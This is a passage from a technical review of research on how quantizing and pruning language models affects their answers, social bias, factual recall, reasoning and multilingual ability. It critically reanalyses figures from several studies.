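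This balance between gains and losses is surprising because, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer becomes right only if it changes to the one correct option. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin between the probabilities of a network's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the average margin was 0.76 when the network was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so small disturbances changed wrong answers more easily. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

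Suppose that network starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000, then loses 30 of them and changes 53 of its 400 wrong answers. If half of those 53 changes land on the correct option, it gains about 26 right answers, and accuracy falls by only 0.4 points even though 56 answers switch between right and wrong. If only a third land on the correct option, as they would if the network guessed randomly among the other three options, it gains 18 and accuracy falls by 1.2 points. The new right answers need not reflect new knowledge, and the network probably had only a slight preference for many of the right answers it lost.

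Flips don't always make a network less useful. When GPT-4 graded longer answers on a ten-point scale, Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.4 to between 6.8 and 7.2 after quantization, but two quantized versions of Llama 2 13B scored about 0.3 points higher than the unquantized model. Dutta and colleagues attribute improvements in smaller models to noise in GPT-4's grading, and noise of that size could also explain some of the larger model's losses. They describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed.

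*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) tested whether compression changes predictions as a random disturbance would, using 802 altered copies of 19 language models. Some copies were pruned or quantized, some had layers removed, and others had random noise added to their weights. Almeida Felicio counted a flip when a copy and its original, given the same text, differed in their most likely next token. Where the two most likely tokens had similar probabilities, compression narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it. For an equal shift in the predicted probabilities, pruning and quantization caused about as many flips as random noise did. The number of flips therefore measures how strongly compression disturbed the network, and isn't enough to establish that compression removed a particular kind of knowledge. Two methods that cause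 equally many flips may still differ in how much those flips matter.

Flips can also come from the testing process. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study that counts only flips beyond those caused by changing the software, restarting it or processing inputs in different batches. In measurements by Rababah and colleagues, the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 17 points below the original on a set of science questions, while a 3-bit version did slightly better than the 8-bit one. This suggests that something other than rounding differed between the tests. Rababah and colleagues also report that 31.8% of answers flipped in Mistral 7B, but this figure includes questions that both networks got wrong. Without those, the rate calculated from their numbers is 15.4%.

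### Changes that affect social groups unevenly

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) applied the same kind of comparison to social bias. They made 50 quantized versions of ten language models and compared 5.1 million responses on 13 datasets. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of responses on two of the multiple-choice datasets flipped between biased and unbiased, as did 21% in a set of longer conversations. Another language model judged the conversations, and on some datasets it found many changes that human checks did not confirm.

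Quantization didn't make the models more biased in general. Their overall bias scores moved in both directions, with effects centred on zero, and only 11.4% of the scores changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. Responses were more likely to flip when the model was uncertain. Between 10% and 20% of the most uncertain responses flipped, compared with less than 2% of the most certain ones on most datasets. Larger models were not consistently more stable, although Dutta and colleagues had found that they flipped less often.

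In one quantized model, biased responses about men rose by 18.6%, and in another, biased responses about short people fell by 14.1%. These are the extremes among many combinations of model, method and group, so chance probably contributed to them. Across all the models, biased responses rose by only 1.6% for men and fell by only 1.1% for short people.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026) make a stronger claim about pruning in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*. They pruned three language models with Wanda, by magnitude and at random, at sparsities from 10% to 70%, and tested them on 12,148 questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. For example, a question might ask which of two people, one old and one young, was forgetful. The right answer is always that nobody can tell, but each question also offers a stereotyped answer and one that goes against the stereotype. The table gives the results for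 Wanda at 0%, 50% and 70% sparsity.

| Network | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.9 → 13.1 → 67.7 | 6.5% → 6.5% → 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4 → 4.5 → 7.1 | 28.2% → 51.9% → 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4 → 5.7 → 19.4 | 14.9% → 14.4% → 38.1% |

When Mistral was pruned to 50% sparsity, its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotyped answers nearly doubled, to well above the 33.3% that random guessing would give. Rath and Maliakkal call this a paradox of smart pruning, because the method that best preserves perplexity increases bias the most. But only one of their three networks showed this pattern at that sparsity. Gemma and Phi gave no more stereotyped answers overall than before, although their perplexity worsened much more than Mistral's. Phi's stereotyped answers fell from 30.1% to 22.4% on questions about age but rose from 7.9% to 10.8% on questions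 about race.

At 70% sparsity, Gemma chose the stereotyped option and the "can't tell" option about a third of the time each, as expected from random guessing. Rath and Maliakkal report that, of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer from the original networks, between 47% and 59% drew at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts after pruning. Random guessing would produce a figure of 87%, so the result shows that the networks had become much less likely to choose "can't tell", but not that pruning had created new prejudices.

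Rath and Maliakkal suggest that this habit depends on weights that matter little for ordinary text, so Wanda, which scores weights on a sample of such text, discards them. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) starts from a related idea and changes SparseGPT's objective so that pruning also accounts for how the network's inputs differ between paired sentences about different groups. Rath and Maliakkal used only one collection of sample text and didn't test whether adding unanswerable questions to it would have preserved Mistral's caution.

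## Which facts and skills language models lose

A count of changed answers doesn't show which abilities a language model has lost. Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Compression*, pointed out that most studies of compressed language models reported perplexity or general accuracy, and few measured the knowledge stored in the weights. Researchers have since tested facts, reasoning and languages separately. Some find that compression damages recall of facts first, and others that facts survive while reasoning breaks down. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in how they test knowledge.

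### Four tests of one fact

Suppose a language model has learned that the Strait of Messina separates Sicily from mainland Italy. Before compression, when asked for the name of the strait, it gives Messina a probability of 70% and Otranto, another strait off southern Italy, 5%. After compression, it gives Messina 25% and Otranto 30%.

In a free-recall test, also called closed-book, the network has to produce the name itself. The compressed network answers "Otranto" and gets no marks.

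A multiple-choice test might offer Messina, Gibraltar, Dover and Hormuz, and take the option with the highest probability as the network's answer. The compressed network then gets the question right, because Otranto, its wrong answer, isn't one of the options. A network with no information about straits would still be right a quarter of the time by guessing.

A third kind of test puts the answer in the prompt, for instance as a name in a paragraph about the geography of Sicily. The network has to find the answer and repeat it, which it could do without having learned the fact.

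The fourth kind takes several steps. To name the strait between the mainland and the island where Archimedes was born, the network has to recall that he came from Syracuse, that Syracuse is in Sicily, and that the Strait of Messina separates Sicily from the mainland. A wrong answer could come from a missing fact or from a failure to combine the facts.

### Two opposite conclusions

In 2023, Yin and colleagues found that pruning harmed a language model's performance on trivia questions less when they supplied a text containing the answers. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They compressed DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights, and several smaller Llama and Qwen networks distilled from it, and concluded that reducing the number of weights harms memorised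 knowledge more than it harms reasoning.

The main evidence comes from pruning the 70-billion-weight Llama network with SparseGPT. The researchers tested recall with MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. They gave the network no source text and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The other tests were AIME 2024 (a difficult mathematics competition), FOLIO (logical deduction) and Temporal Sequences (working out when someone was free).

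| Sparsity | Recall (MuSiQue) | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.8 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 21.4 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 13.8 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 12.8 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |

Recall fell sharply between 30% and 40% sparsity, and AIME between 40% and 50%. At 40%, the network kept 63% of its recall score and 90% of its AIME score. At 50%, the sparsity most studies use, it kept 58% of its recall score but only 42% of its AIME score. These results come from single runs, and AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three points.

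Zhang and colleagues also point out that a distilled Qwen network with 32 billion weights matched the Llama network at reasoning but scored about half as high on recall. That comparison is weak evidence about compression, because the two networks learned from different data before distillation.

*UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its August 2026 version covers seven compression methods and more than 40 datasets. It reports a "knowledge bias", meaning that compressed networks keep most of their factual knowledge but get worse at multi-step reasoning, multilingual tasks and following instructions. After pruning to 50% sparsity with Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 83.7% of its original score on knowledge tests and 40.2% on reasoning tests.

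### What guessing adds to the knowledge score

All the tests in that knowledge score are multiple choice. They include MMLU, the broad test of general knowledge; ARC, a set of school science questions; and HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense more than facts. For each test, von Rad and colleagues divide the compressed network's accuracy by the original's, then average the ratios.

Von Rad and colleagues' method makes a network that has lost its knowledge look better than it is. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 61.4% on MMLU before compression. If it lost all its knowledge and picked among the four options at random, it would score about 25%, and the method would count 41% of its knowledge as kept. When they pruned it with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, its MMLU accuracy fell to 27.6%, close to chance, but its overall knowledge score was still 61%.

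We can correct for guessing if we assume that a network either knows an answer or picks an option at random. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of c, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c. The share of its knowledge that survives compression is then

$$\frac{k_{\text{compressed}}}{k_{\text{original}}}=\frac{a_{\text{compressed}}-c}{a_{\text{original}}-c}$$

Pruning with Wanda to 50% sparsity lowered MMLU accuracy from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is 66% of the original score. Subtracting the 25% expected from random guessing from both scores gives a corrected figure of (40.6 − 25)/(61.4 − 25), or 43%. This correction is crude because it assumes that a network picks at random among all four options when it can't answer a question, but it may be able to rule some out, as in the Messina example.

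The next table shows von Rad and colleagues' results with this correction applied. GSM8K consists of school math word problems, and MATH-500 of harder, competition-style problems. Neither test needs the correction, because the network has to write out the answer. All figures are percentages of the original score.

| Network and method | MMLU, uncorrected | MMLU, corrected | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
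| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda, 50% | 66 | 43 | 25 | 25 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SparseGPT, 50% | 79 | 64 | 48 | 28 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPTQ, 4-bit | 100 | 100 | 93 | 66 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, half the layers removed, distilled | 99 | 99 | 39 | 19 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, layers narrowed, distilled | 94 | 91 | 67 | 41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda, 50% | 93 | 90 | 87 | 56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SparseGPT, 50% | 93 | 89 | 86 | 57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GPTQ, 4-bit | 99 | 98 | 100 | 96 |

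GPTQ is a quantization method that rounds weights and adjusts others to compensate, much as SparseGPT does when it removes them.

The correction narrows the gap between knowledge and reasoning losses but does not close it. For the pruned Qwen networks, MMLU and GSM8K scores fell by about the same amount, and only scores on the harder mathematics fell much further. For LLaMA, reasoning declined more than knowledge under every method.

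Guessing also inflates the reasoning score. One of its three parts, the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, is multiple choice with four options per question, and the original LLaMA scored only 33.3% on it. Random guessing would keep 75% of that score. Without GPQA-Diamond, Wanda's reasoning figure would have been about 25% instead of 40%.

### Free recall in the same pruned network

Finding out whether facts go first also requires comparing free recall with other tests in the same network. Kurz and colleagues pruned networks to 50% sparsity without retraining, then ran three suitable tests. MKQA tests free recall, ARC is multiple choice with no source text, and Belebele asks multiple-choice questions about a passage in the prompt. The table gives their results for SparseGPT when the sample text used for pruning was in the same language as the test. The percentages show how much of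 the original score remained, with the score expected from guessing subtracted for ARC and Belebele.

| Network and language | Free recall | Multiple choice from memory | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B, English | 32.1 → 17.1 (53%) | 46.6 → 41.5 (76%) | 86.4 → 82.1 (93%) |
| Llama 3 8B, German | 27.0 → 10.3 (38%) | 38.1 → 32.0 (53%) | 66.1 → 54.3 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B, Spanish | 27.4 → 13.2 (48%) | 39.0 → 34.5 (68%) | 72.2 → 58.8 (72%) |
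| Llama 3 8B, Russian | 16.6 → 7.4 (45%) | 36.4 → 32.2 (63%) | 61.0 → 49.7 (69%) |

In all four cases, the networks lost the most on free recall and the least on questions about a passage. The percentages in the middle column are rough, because the original networks were only 11 to 22 points above guessing on ARC and the scores have a margin of error of two or three points. That margin is much too small to explain the difference between free recall and questions about a passage.

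The table leaves out English for Llama 3 because its original scores look unreliable. The unpruned network scored 42.1% on Belebele in English and 31.4% on MMLU, and every pruned version did better on both. Pruning is unlikely to have added knowledge, so the original network more likely responded badly to the test format, especially since von Rad and colleagues measured 61.4% on MMLU for the closely related LLaMA-3.1-8B.

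These results support the claim that recall deteriorates before the ability to use information in the prompt. They are also compatible with von Rad and colleagues' results, because a network can lose half its free recall while its multiple-choice scores fall much less. Merullo and colleagues found the same order with an entirely different editing method, removing low-curvature weights. But none of these comparisons uses the same facts in every format. A stronger test would cover each fact in all four formats, before and after pruning.

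### Why long calculations fail

A small drop in accuracy at each step can make a model much less likely to complete a long calculation correctly. Suppose a GSM8K problem takes eight steps, all of which must be right, and that errors are independent. The original LLaMA solved 76.8% of the problems, which corresponds to 96.8% accuracy per step, since 0.968⁸ is about 0.77. After pruning with Wanda, it solved 19.5%, which corresponds to 81.5% per step.

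On this calculation, reliability per step fell by 16%, the same as the overall knowledge score, in which most questions need only one answer. The match is partly coincidence, because real problems vary in length and networks sometimes correct their own mistakes. Still, the calculation shows that a large difference between two test scores need not mean that pruning harms reasoning in particular.

Zhang and colleagues found that performance collapses at lower sparsity on harder tests. Their Llama network solved no AIME problems at 60% sparsity but still scored 95.6% on Temporal Sequences. Von Rad and colleagues suggest a similar pattern for quantization, where small rounding errors may build up over a long chain of reasoning.

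Some failures at multi-step questions are failures of recall. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked quantized networks questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", which requires first identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder. When they quantized Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with a method called AWQ, accuracy on the first step, such as naming the singer, fell from 25.0% to 22.1%, while accuracy on the second, such as naming his mother, hardly changed. Accuracy on the full question fell by about the same proportion as on the first step, from 20.6% to 18.1%, so worse recall of the first fact was enough to account for the drop.

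Other parts of that experiment are hard to trust. Rounding the weights of Llama 3 8B with AWQ appeared to more than quadruple its two-step accuracy, from 4.5% to 19.6%. For each Qwen network, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions made with the software package BitsAndBytes have identical scores to two decimal places on all three measures, although they gave different results on single facts. Differences in the prompts or a mix-up of files would explain these results better than rounding would.

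### Compression method, retraining and model family

Quantization usually does less damage than pruning, even when it shrinks the network more. Weights stored in 4 bits take up about a quarter of the space of 16-bit weights, while 50% sparsity removes only half the weights. Yet LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 93% of its GSM8K score when quantized with GPTQ and 48% when pruned with SparseGPT.

The compression method can also change which ability suffers more. Zhang and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-weight Llama network in several ways and averaged three runs of each. The uncompressed network scored 65.6% on AIME and 21.6 on recall.

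| Method | AIME | Share kept | Recall | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 66.7 | 102% | 18.2 | 84% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 46.7 | 71% | 11.9 | 55% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 23.3 | 36% | 13.5 | 63% |

Rounding to 3 bits harmed recall more than mathematics, and pruning did the reverse. Recall was slightly worse at 3 bits than after pruning. Zhang and colleagues recommend quantization over pruning for tasks that depend on stored knowledge. This is sensible at 4 bits, but not clearly so at 3.

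In von Rad and colleagues' results, the strongest case of knowledge surviving without reasoning is the LLaMA network that lost half its layers and was then retrained by distillation from the original. It kept 99% of its MMLU score and 39% of its GSM8K score, but it may have relearned the facts during distillation. A version with narrower layers instead of fewer kept 67% of its GSM8K score after the same distillation. This suggests that having enough layers matters for calculation, perhaps because each step has to build on the result of an earlier one.

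The choice of model made at least as much difference as the choice of test. After the same pruning with Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 25% of its GSM8K score and Qwen-2.5-7B kept 87%. We can't attribute this gap to the models' generations, because they also differ in design and training data. In a series of Qwen-3 reasoning models, larger versions were generally more robust to pruning, while those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights kept between 6% and 25% of their original GSM8K scores.

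Instruction following usually got worse as well, though the evidence comes from one test on which the original LLaMA scored only 28.3%. Pruning with Wanda lowered the score to 20.7%, and the two distilled LLaMA networks scored 14.0% and 12.7%.

Von Rad and colleagues also checked whether networks that kept their abilities stayed safe. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the share of performance that a network kept had almost no rank correlation with its safety score (−0.04) and only weak correlations with fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33). With so few combinations, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, some networks that did well on ability tests became less safe. For example, Qwen pruned with Wanda kept 90% of its knowledge score but 77% of its safety score.

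### How the sample text shapes what survives

Wanda and SparseGPT use sample text, called calibration data, that usually comes from ordinary web pages. These pages contain few worked calculations, so the methods may treat weights that matter mainly for calculation as unimportant.

Von Rad and colleagues tested this by replacing the web pages with questions from MATH, GSM8K and ARC. At the same sparsity, the pruned LLaMA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%, or from 48% to 72% of its original score, while knowledge scores held up. Much of the apparent weakness in reasoning therefore came from the choice of sample text rather than from pruning itself.

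However, the new sample included the same kind of problems as the GSM8K test, so the network may have kept what it needed for GSM8K rather than for reasoning in general. The same change of sample did not significantly improve quantized networks, possibly because quantization keeps every weight in some form, so a poor sample can do less harm. Von Rad and colleagues tried only samples made for reasoning, so it is unknown whether a sample full of obscure facts would protect recall in the same way.

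A related explanation suggested for the knowledge bias is that developers routinely check their compression methods on MMLU and ARC and keep the ones that do well. Over time, this would favour methods that preserve scores on those tests, whether or not they preserve anything else.

Kurz and colleagues varied the language of the sample instead of its subject. A sample in the test language always gave the lowest perplexity, but it gave the best accuracy in only 58% of the comparisons for Llama 3 and 46% for Aya 23. Mixing two, five or seven languages didn't reliably improve the results either.

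They propose that pruning keeps features specific to a language, such as its grammar, but loses language-agnostic features that knowledge and reasoning depend on. To separate the two, they ran the same 900 Belebele questions, each with its passage, through the network in six languages and averaged the activations for each language. They found the few directions in which these averages differed. They treated the part of an activation along those directions as language-specific and the rest as language-agnostic.

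When the language of the sample matched, pruning had less effect on the language-specific part in the early layers, the final layers and some middle layers. Its effect on the rest was about the same whichever sample was used. This explains why a matching sample improves perplexity more than accuracy.

Kurz and colleagues also found that pruning changed the language-agnostic part more than the language-specific part in the middle layers, and concluded that pruning does more harm to knowledge and reasoning. But the language-agnostic part is also much larger. The language-specific part covers at most five of the 4,096 dimensions of an activation in Llama 3 8B, because it is based on differences between six averages, and everything else counts as language-agnostic. If pruning disturbed all directions equally, well over 99% of the squared change would fall in the language-agnostic part, even if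 pruning had no special effect on knowledge.

The analysis of individual units, however, is evidence against the idea that pruning spares whatever is specific to a language. After pruning, how often a unit was active changed more for units that had been active mainly in one language than for units that had been active in all languages. The results on sample text are therefore better supported than the proposed explanation for them.

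### Weight matrices that matter for reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the weights that reasoning depends on. In Llama and Qwen networks, the feed-forward part of each layer has three matrices. The up projection turns the layer's input into a longer list of numbers, the gate projection determines how much of each number to pass on, and the down projection shortens the list to its original length.

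They used GPT-4o to mark passages in 120 outputs where a network was backtracking, expressing uncertainty, trying out examples or adding knowledge. For each matrix and each of these behaviours, they calculated how the average activation in the marked passages differed from the average over whole outputs. They then estimated how strongly the loss on those passages would respond if the activations moved in that direction:

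$$I\approx\frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{s} u^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(s)}{\partial a}\right|$$

Here u is the difference in average activations, rescaled to a standard length; a is the matrix's activation; L(s) is the loss on a marked passage s; and n is the number of outputs containing the behaviour. A high I means the matrix strongly influences the behaviour.

In the 8-billion-weight Llama distilled from R1, the up projection in the last of the 32 layers had the highest score. To check this, Zhang and colleagues rounded one matrix at a time to 3 bits and left the rest unchanged. The original model averaged 65.2% accuracy on the three reasoning tests.

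| Matrix rounded to 3 bits | Importance | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, up projection | Highest of all | 20.0 | 48.9 |
| Last layer, gate projection | Second in its layer | 33.3 | 54.2 |
| Last layer, attention values | Lowest in its layer | 43.3 | 63.6 |
| Layer 31, up projection | Second among up projections | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| First layer, up projection | Lowest among up projections | 6.7 | 50.5 |

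Rounding the last layer's up projection, which holds only 0.7% of the weights, lowered performance by 16.3 points. The importance score was badly wrong for the first layer's up projection, which it ranked lowest of the 32. Rounding that projection did nearly as much harm overall as rounding the last layer's, and more harm on AIME. An error in the first layer passes through all the others, and an estimate based on small changes at one point may not capture how the error grows.

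In a second test, Zhang and colleagues used a version of the same network that AWQ had rounded to 3 bits throughout. They restored the last layer's three feed-forward matrices, about 2% of all weights, to 16 bits. Average accuracy rose from 46.0% to 52.6%, while the recall score barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. They take this as a sign that recall depends on the number of weights. But the network's recall score was only 4.4 before quantization, so there was little to restore.

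The last layer also seems to matter for recalling facts. Wang and colleagues measured how much each unit raised the probability of the correct answer to a factual question. After quantization, this contribution fell most in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama 3 8B, it fell in the middle and later layers but rose in the final ones. Some contributions had to fall somewhere, because the researchers chose types of fact on which accuracy had dropped.

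### Which facts go first

Wang and colleagues tested recall of single facts with 9,696 questions covering 26 types of relation, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. Quantization to 8 bits barely changed accuracy. At 4 bits, accuracy fell from 63.3% to between 60.1% and 60.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 77.6% to about 72% for Llama 3 8B. Average recall fell much less than it does at 50% sparsity, but some relations lost more than others. The table gives percent accuracy for some of the relations in Qwen2.5-7B.

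| Relation | Original | BitsAndBytes, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest city of a country | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Headquarters of a company | 59 | 54 | 56 | 59 |
| Chief executive of a company | 49 | 39 | 45 | 46 |
| Father of a person | 45 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| Mother of a person | 39 | 32 | 34 | 33 |
| University of a person | 47 | 46 | 48 | 47 |
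| Instrument a person plays | 44 | 46 | 42 | 43 |

The network kept all its correct answers about capitals but lost some about parents and chief executives. Merullo and colleagues had found a similar contrast between large cities and chief executives. Wang and colleagues conclude that relations are more fragile when the original network answered only some of the questions about them correctly. This fits parents and chief executives but not universities and instruments, where the original network also answered fewer than half the questions correctly, yet almost none of those answers were lost. Part of the reason may be that some answers are easier to guess. A network that has lost some information about a musician can still guess "guitar", but it has little chance of guessing a mother's name.

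They also say that smaller models lose more, although the difference is tiny in their results for Qwen. With AWQ, accuracy fell by 2.7 points in the 7-billion-weight network and 2.5 points in the 14-billion-weight one, and with BitsAndBytes the larger network lost slightly more. With 4-bit GPTQ, the larger network's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 25.2%, and it even lost a fifth of the capitals. Other 4-bit versions of the same network stayed above 70%, so this was probably due to a faulty file or test rather than a typical effect of rounding.

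Capitals are well known, so they don't show how recall changes with obscurity. *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, a post by Migdał on the blog of the company Quesma, reports a test of this on 55 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B. The post was not peer-reviewed. The questions come from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which has 1,400 in seven tiers of 200, from very well known to very obscure. The unquantized network scored as follows.

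| Tier | Example | Original network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strait between Sicily and mainland Italy | 99.5% |
| 2 | Second-largest moon of Saturn | 97.5% |
| 3 | Composer of the opera *Prince Igor* | 78.5% |
| 4 | Highest mountain in Oceania | 38% |
| 5 | Year a Norwegian Olympic museum opened | 10% |
| 6 | Research field of a particular computer scientist | 3% |
| 7 | Year a bridge in a Spanish village opened | 4% |

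Migdał reports that versions of 5 bits or more answered as well as the original, but accuracy dropped at 3 bits and fell more steeply at 2, with the most obscure facts disappearing first. In earlier tests, however, the same model's drawings of a pelican on a bicycle were no worse at 4 bits and only slightly worse at 3.

The claim about obscure facts rests mainly on the middle tiers. In the bottom two, the original network answered only six and eight questions correctly out of 200, so losing two or three answers would be a large relative loss. The tiers also differ in the kind of question as well as in obscurity. A language model wrote most of the easy questions, which cover many subjects, while the hardest tier has only questions about exact years and similar details of places and institutions, and about researchers' fields. A network may lose exact years more easily than names, even when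 the facts are equally well known.

Migdał found a correlation of −0.98 between a version's accuracy and its average KL divergence, which measures how far its predictions had moved from the original's. This suggests that rounding disturbs the whole network, and that the first facts lost are those whose right answer was only slightly more probable than a wrong one. Almeida Felicio reached a similar conclusion about changed answers from a comparison with random noise.

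According to Li, facts should be harder to compress than skills because a network can add two numbers by following a rule but has to store the year a museum opened. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Earlier studies that Li cites estimate that a language model can store 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per weight. A network with 27 billion weights could then hold at least 54 billion bits, or about six billion such years. If it were nearly full, the same facts would no longer fit once each weight had only two bits, which is consistent with the range where Migdał saw the steepest losses.

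That match may be a coincidence. Capacity limits what the best possible training could store, but rounding the weights of a finished network is not designed to use the remaining space well. Migdał gives this as the reason recall falls faster under heavy quantization than it does from larger to smaller trained models. Li's evidence also comes from separately trained models. Across 93 of them, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, and newer models recalled no more facts than older ones of the same size. The relation with size is partly a result of how Li chose the questions, because Li removed those that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right.

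### The same facts in other languages

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression harms other languages more than English. For the pruned LLaMA networks, this conclusion depends on what they include in the multilingual score. Half of that score comes from BBQ, an English test of social bias, and half from a version of MMLU in 14 languages. The MMLU half gives a more direct comparison.

| LLaMA-3.1-8B | English MMLU, share kept | Multilingual MMLU, share kept |
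|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 66% | 73% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 79% | 83% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 100% | 88% |
| Half the layers removed, distilled | 99% | 76% |
| Layers narrowed, distilled | 94% | 76% |

These shares are not corrected for guessing, but correcting them does not change the order for the two pruned networks. GPTQ and distillation did more harm in other languages than in English, but pruning did not. The two tests use different selections of questions, so small differences between their results mean little.

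The results differ for free recall. Kurz and colleagues asked the same questions in every language, which makes their test well suited to comparing languages. When they pruned Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT and English sample text, the model kept 58% of its score in English, 48% in Spanish, 41% in Russian, 32% in German and 4% in Arabic. With Arabic sample text, it kept 43% in Arabic and 54% in English.

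The pruned network must therefore have been able to answer some questions in English that it got wrong in Arabic. Changing the sample text from English to Arabic raised its Arabic score from 0.4 to 3.9 without adding any facts. For these questions, the network may have kept the fact but lost the ability to understand the question or express the answer in Arabic.

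## Whether the missing knowledge is deleted or only hard to reach

Asking the question in English instead of Arabic recovered some facts that the pruned Llama 3 8B seemed to have lost. Other facts are not recovered so easily, which makes it hard to tell whether the network still stores them.

In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2024) call knowledge "forgotten" if compression has erased it and the network can only relearn it from an outside source, and "displaced" if the weights still hold it but the usual input no longer leads to it.

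Changing the prompt while leaving the compressed weights alone can help distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose a network no longer names the Strait of Messina. If the name is displaced, some prompt that doesn't contain it should bring it back, whereas if it is forgotten, no such prompt will work except by luck. A single success is therefore strong evidence that the name was displaced, as long as the prompt didn't supply the answer and the network was unlikely to guess it. A failure shows only that the prompts tried so far don't work.

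### Learned prompts and added weights

Hoang and colleagues compressed two language models, LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B, either by rounding their weights to 3 bits with GPTQ or by pruning half of the weights with SparseGPT. They then tried to repair the damage without changing the compressed weights.

One repair was a learned prompt, a list of vectors that is placed in front of every input and trained to improve the network's text predictions. The vectors don't have to correspond to words. Another was LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices A and B to a layer, so that it computes Wx + BAx while W stays fixed. Hoang and colleagues linked LoRA to forgetting, because the added weights can store relearned knowledge, and prompts to displacement, because they only redirect the network. They trained every repair on about 41 million tokens of the general text already used as calibration data.

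They also introduced a method that chooses a prompt for each input. It keeps two learned prompts, of 50 and 100 tokens, and masks the one that gets less attention from the input. The table gives average scores over nine tests and over the five of them that cover world knowledge. The scores for LoRA and single prompts are for the best of three sizes.

| Network and compression | Tests | No repair | LoRA | One prompt | Prompt chosen per input |
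|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 3-bit | All nine | 57.6 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| | Knowledge | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, 50% sparsity | All nine | 57.2 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| | Knowledge | 48.8 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B, 3-bit | All nine | 51.5 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| | Knowledge | 42.1 | 42.8 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| OPT-6.7B, 50% sparsity | All nine | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
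| | Knowledge | 41.7 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 |

The prompts did about as well as LoRA or slightly better, although together they have only about 600,000 trained parameters, compared with 4.4 to 9.4 million for LoRA. Their advantage was clearest on knowledge questions in the 3-bit LLaMA. Because redirecting the input worked as well as adding weights, Hoang and colleagues concluded that compression mostly displaces knowledge rather than deleting it.

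The gains are too small to support such a broad conclusion. The largest is 1.2 points over all nine tests and 1.6 points on knowledge. Hoang and colleagues' tables don't include the original networks' scores, so we can't tell what share of the damage any of these repairs undid. If compression lowered a network's score by five points and a prompt restored one, most of the loss would remain unexplained.

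Comparing prompts with LoRA also doesn't separate the hypotheses cleanly. LoRA can either restore access to a fact or store a new one, so the two repairs could do equally well whichever hypothesis is true. The 600,000 numbers in a learned prompt could store some facts from the training text, or the general style of a good answer. The prompt may also help any network, compressed or not. Training the same kind of prompt for the original network would test this, because if the original gained as much, the prompt would not be repairing compression damage. Hoang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

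Individual results are mixed too. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the chosen prompts raised the 3-bit LLaMA's score from 33.0 to 36.4, above LoRA's best score of 34.9. They raised the pruned LLaMA's score from 28.9 to 30.4, but LoRA reached 33.3. For the pruned OPT, the chosen prompts and a single 100-token prompt have identical scores on every test, which suggests that either the method picked that prompt every time or the table contains a mistake.

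Hoang and colleagues also report that attention patterns moved further from the original network's with prompts than with LoRA, and they interpret this as redirection. But putting 100 extra tokens in front of an input changes attention patterns whether or not the prompt helps the network reach the missing knowledge.

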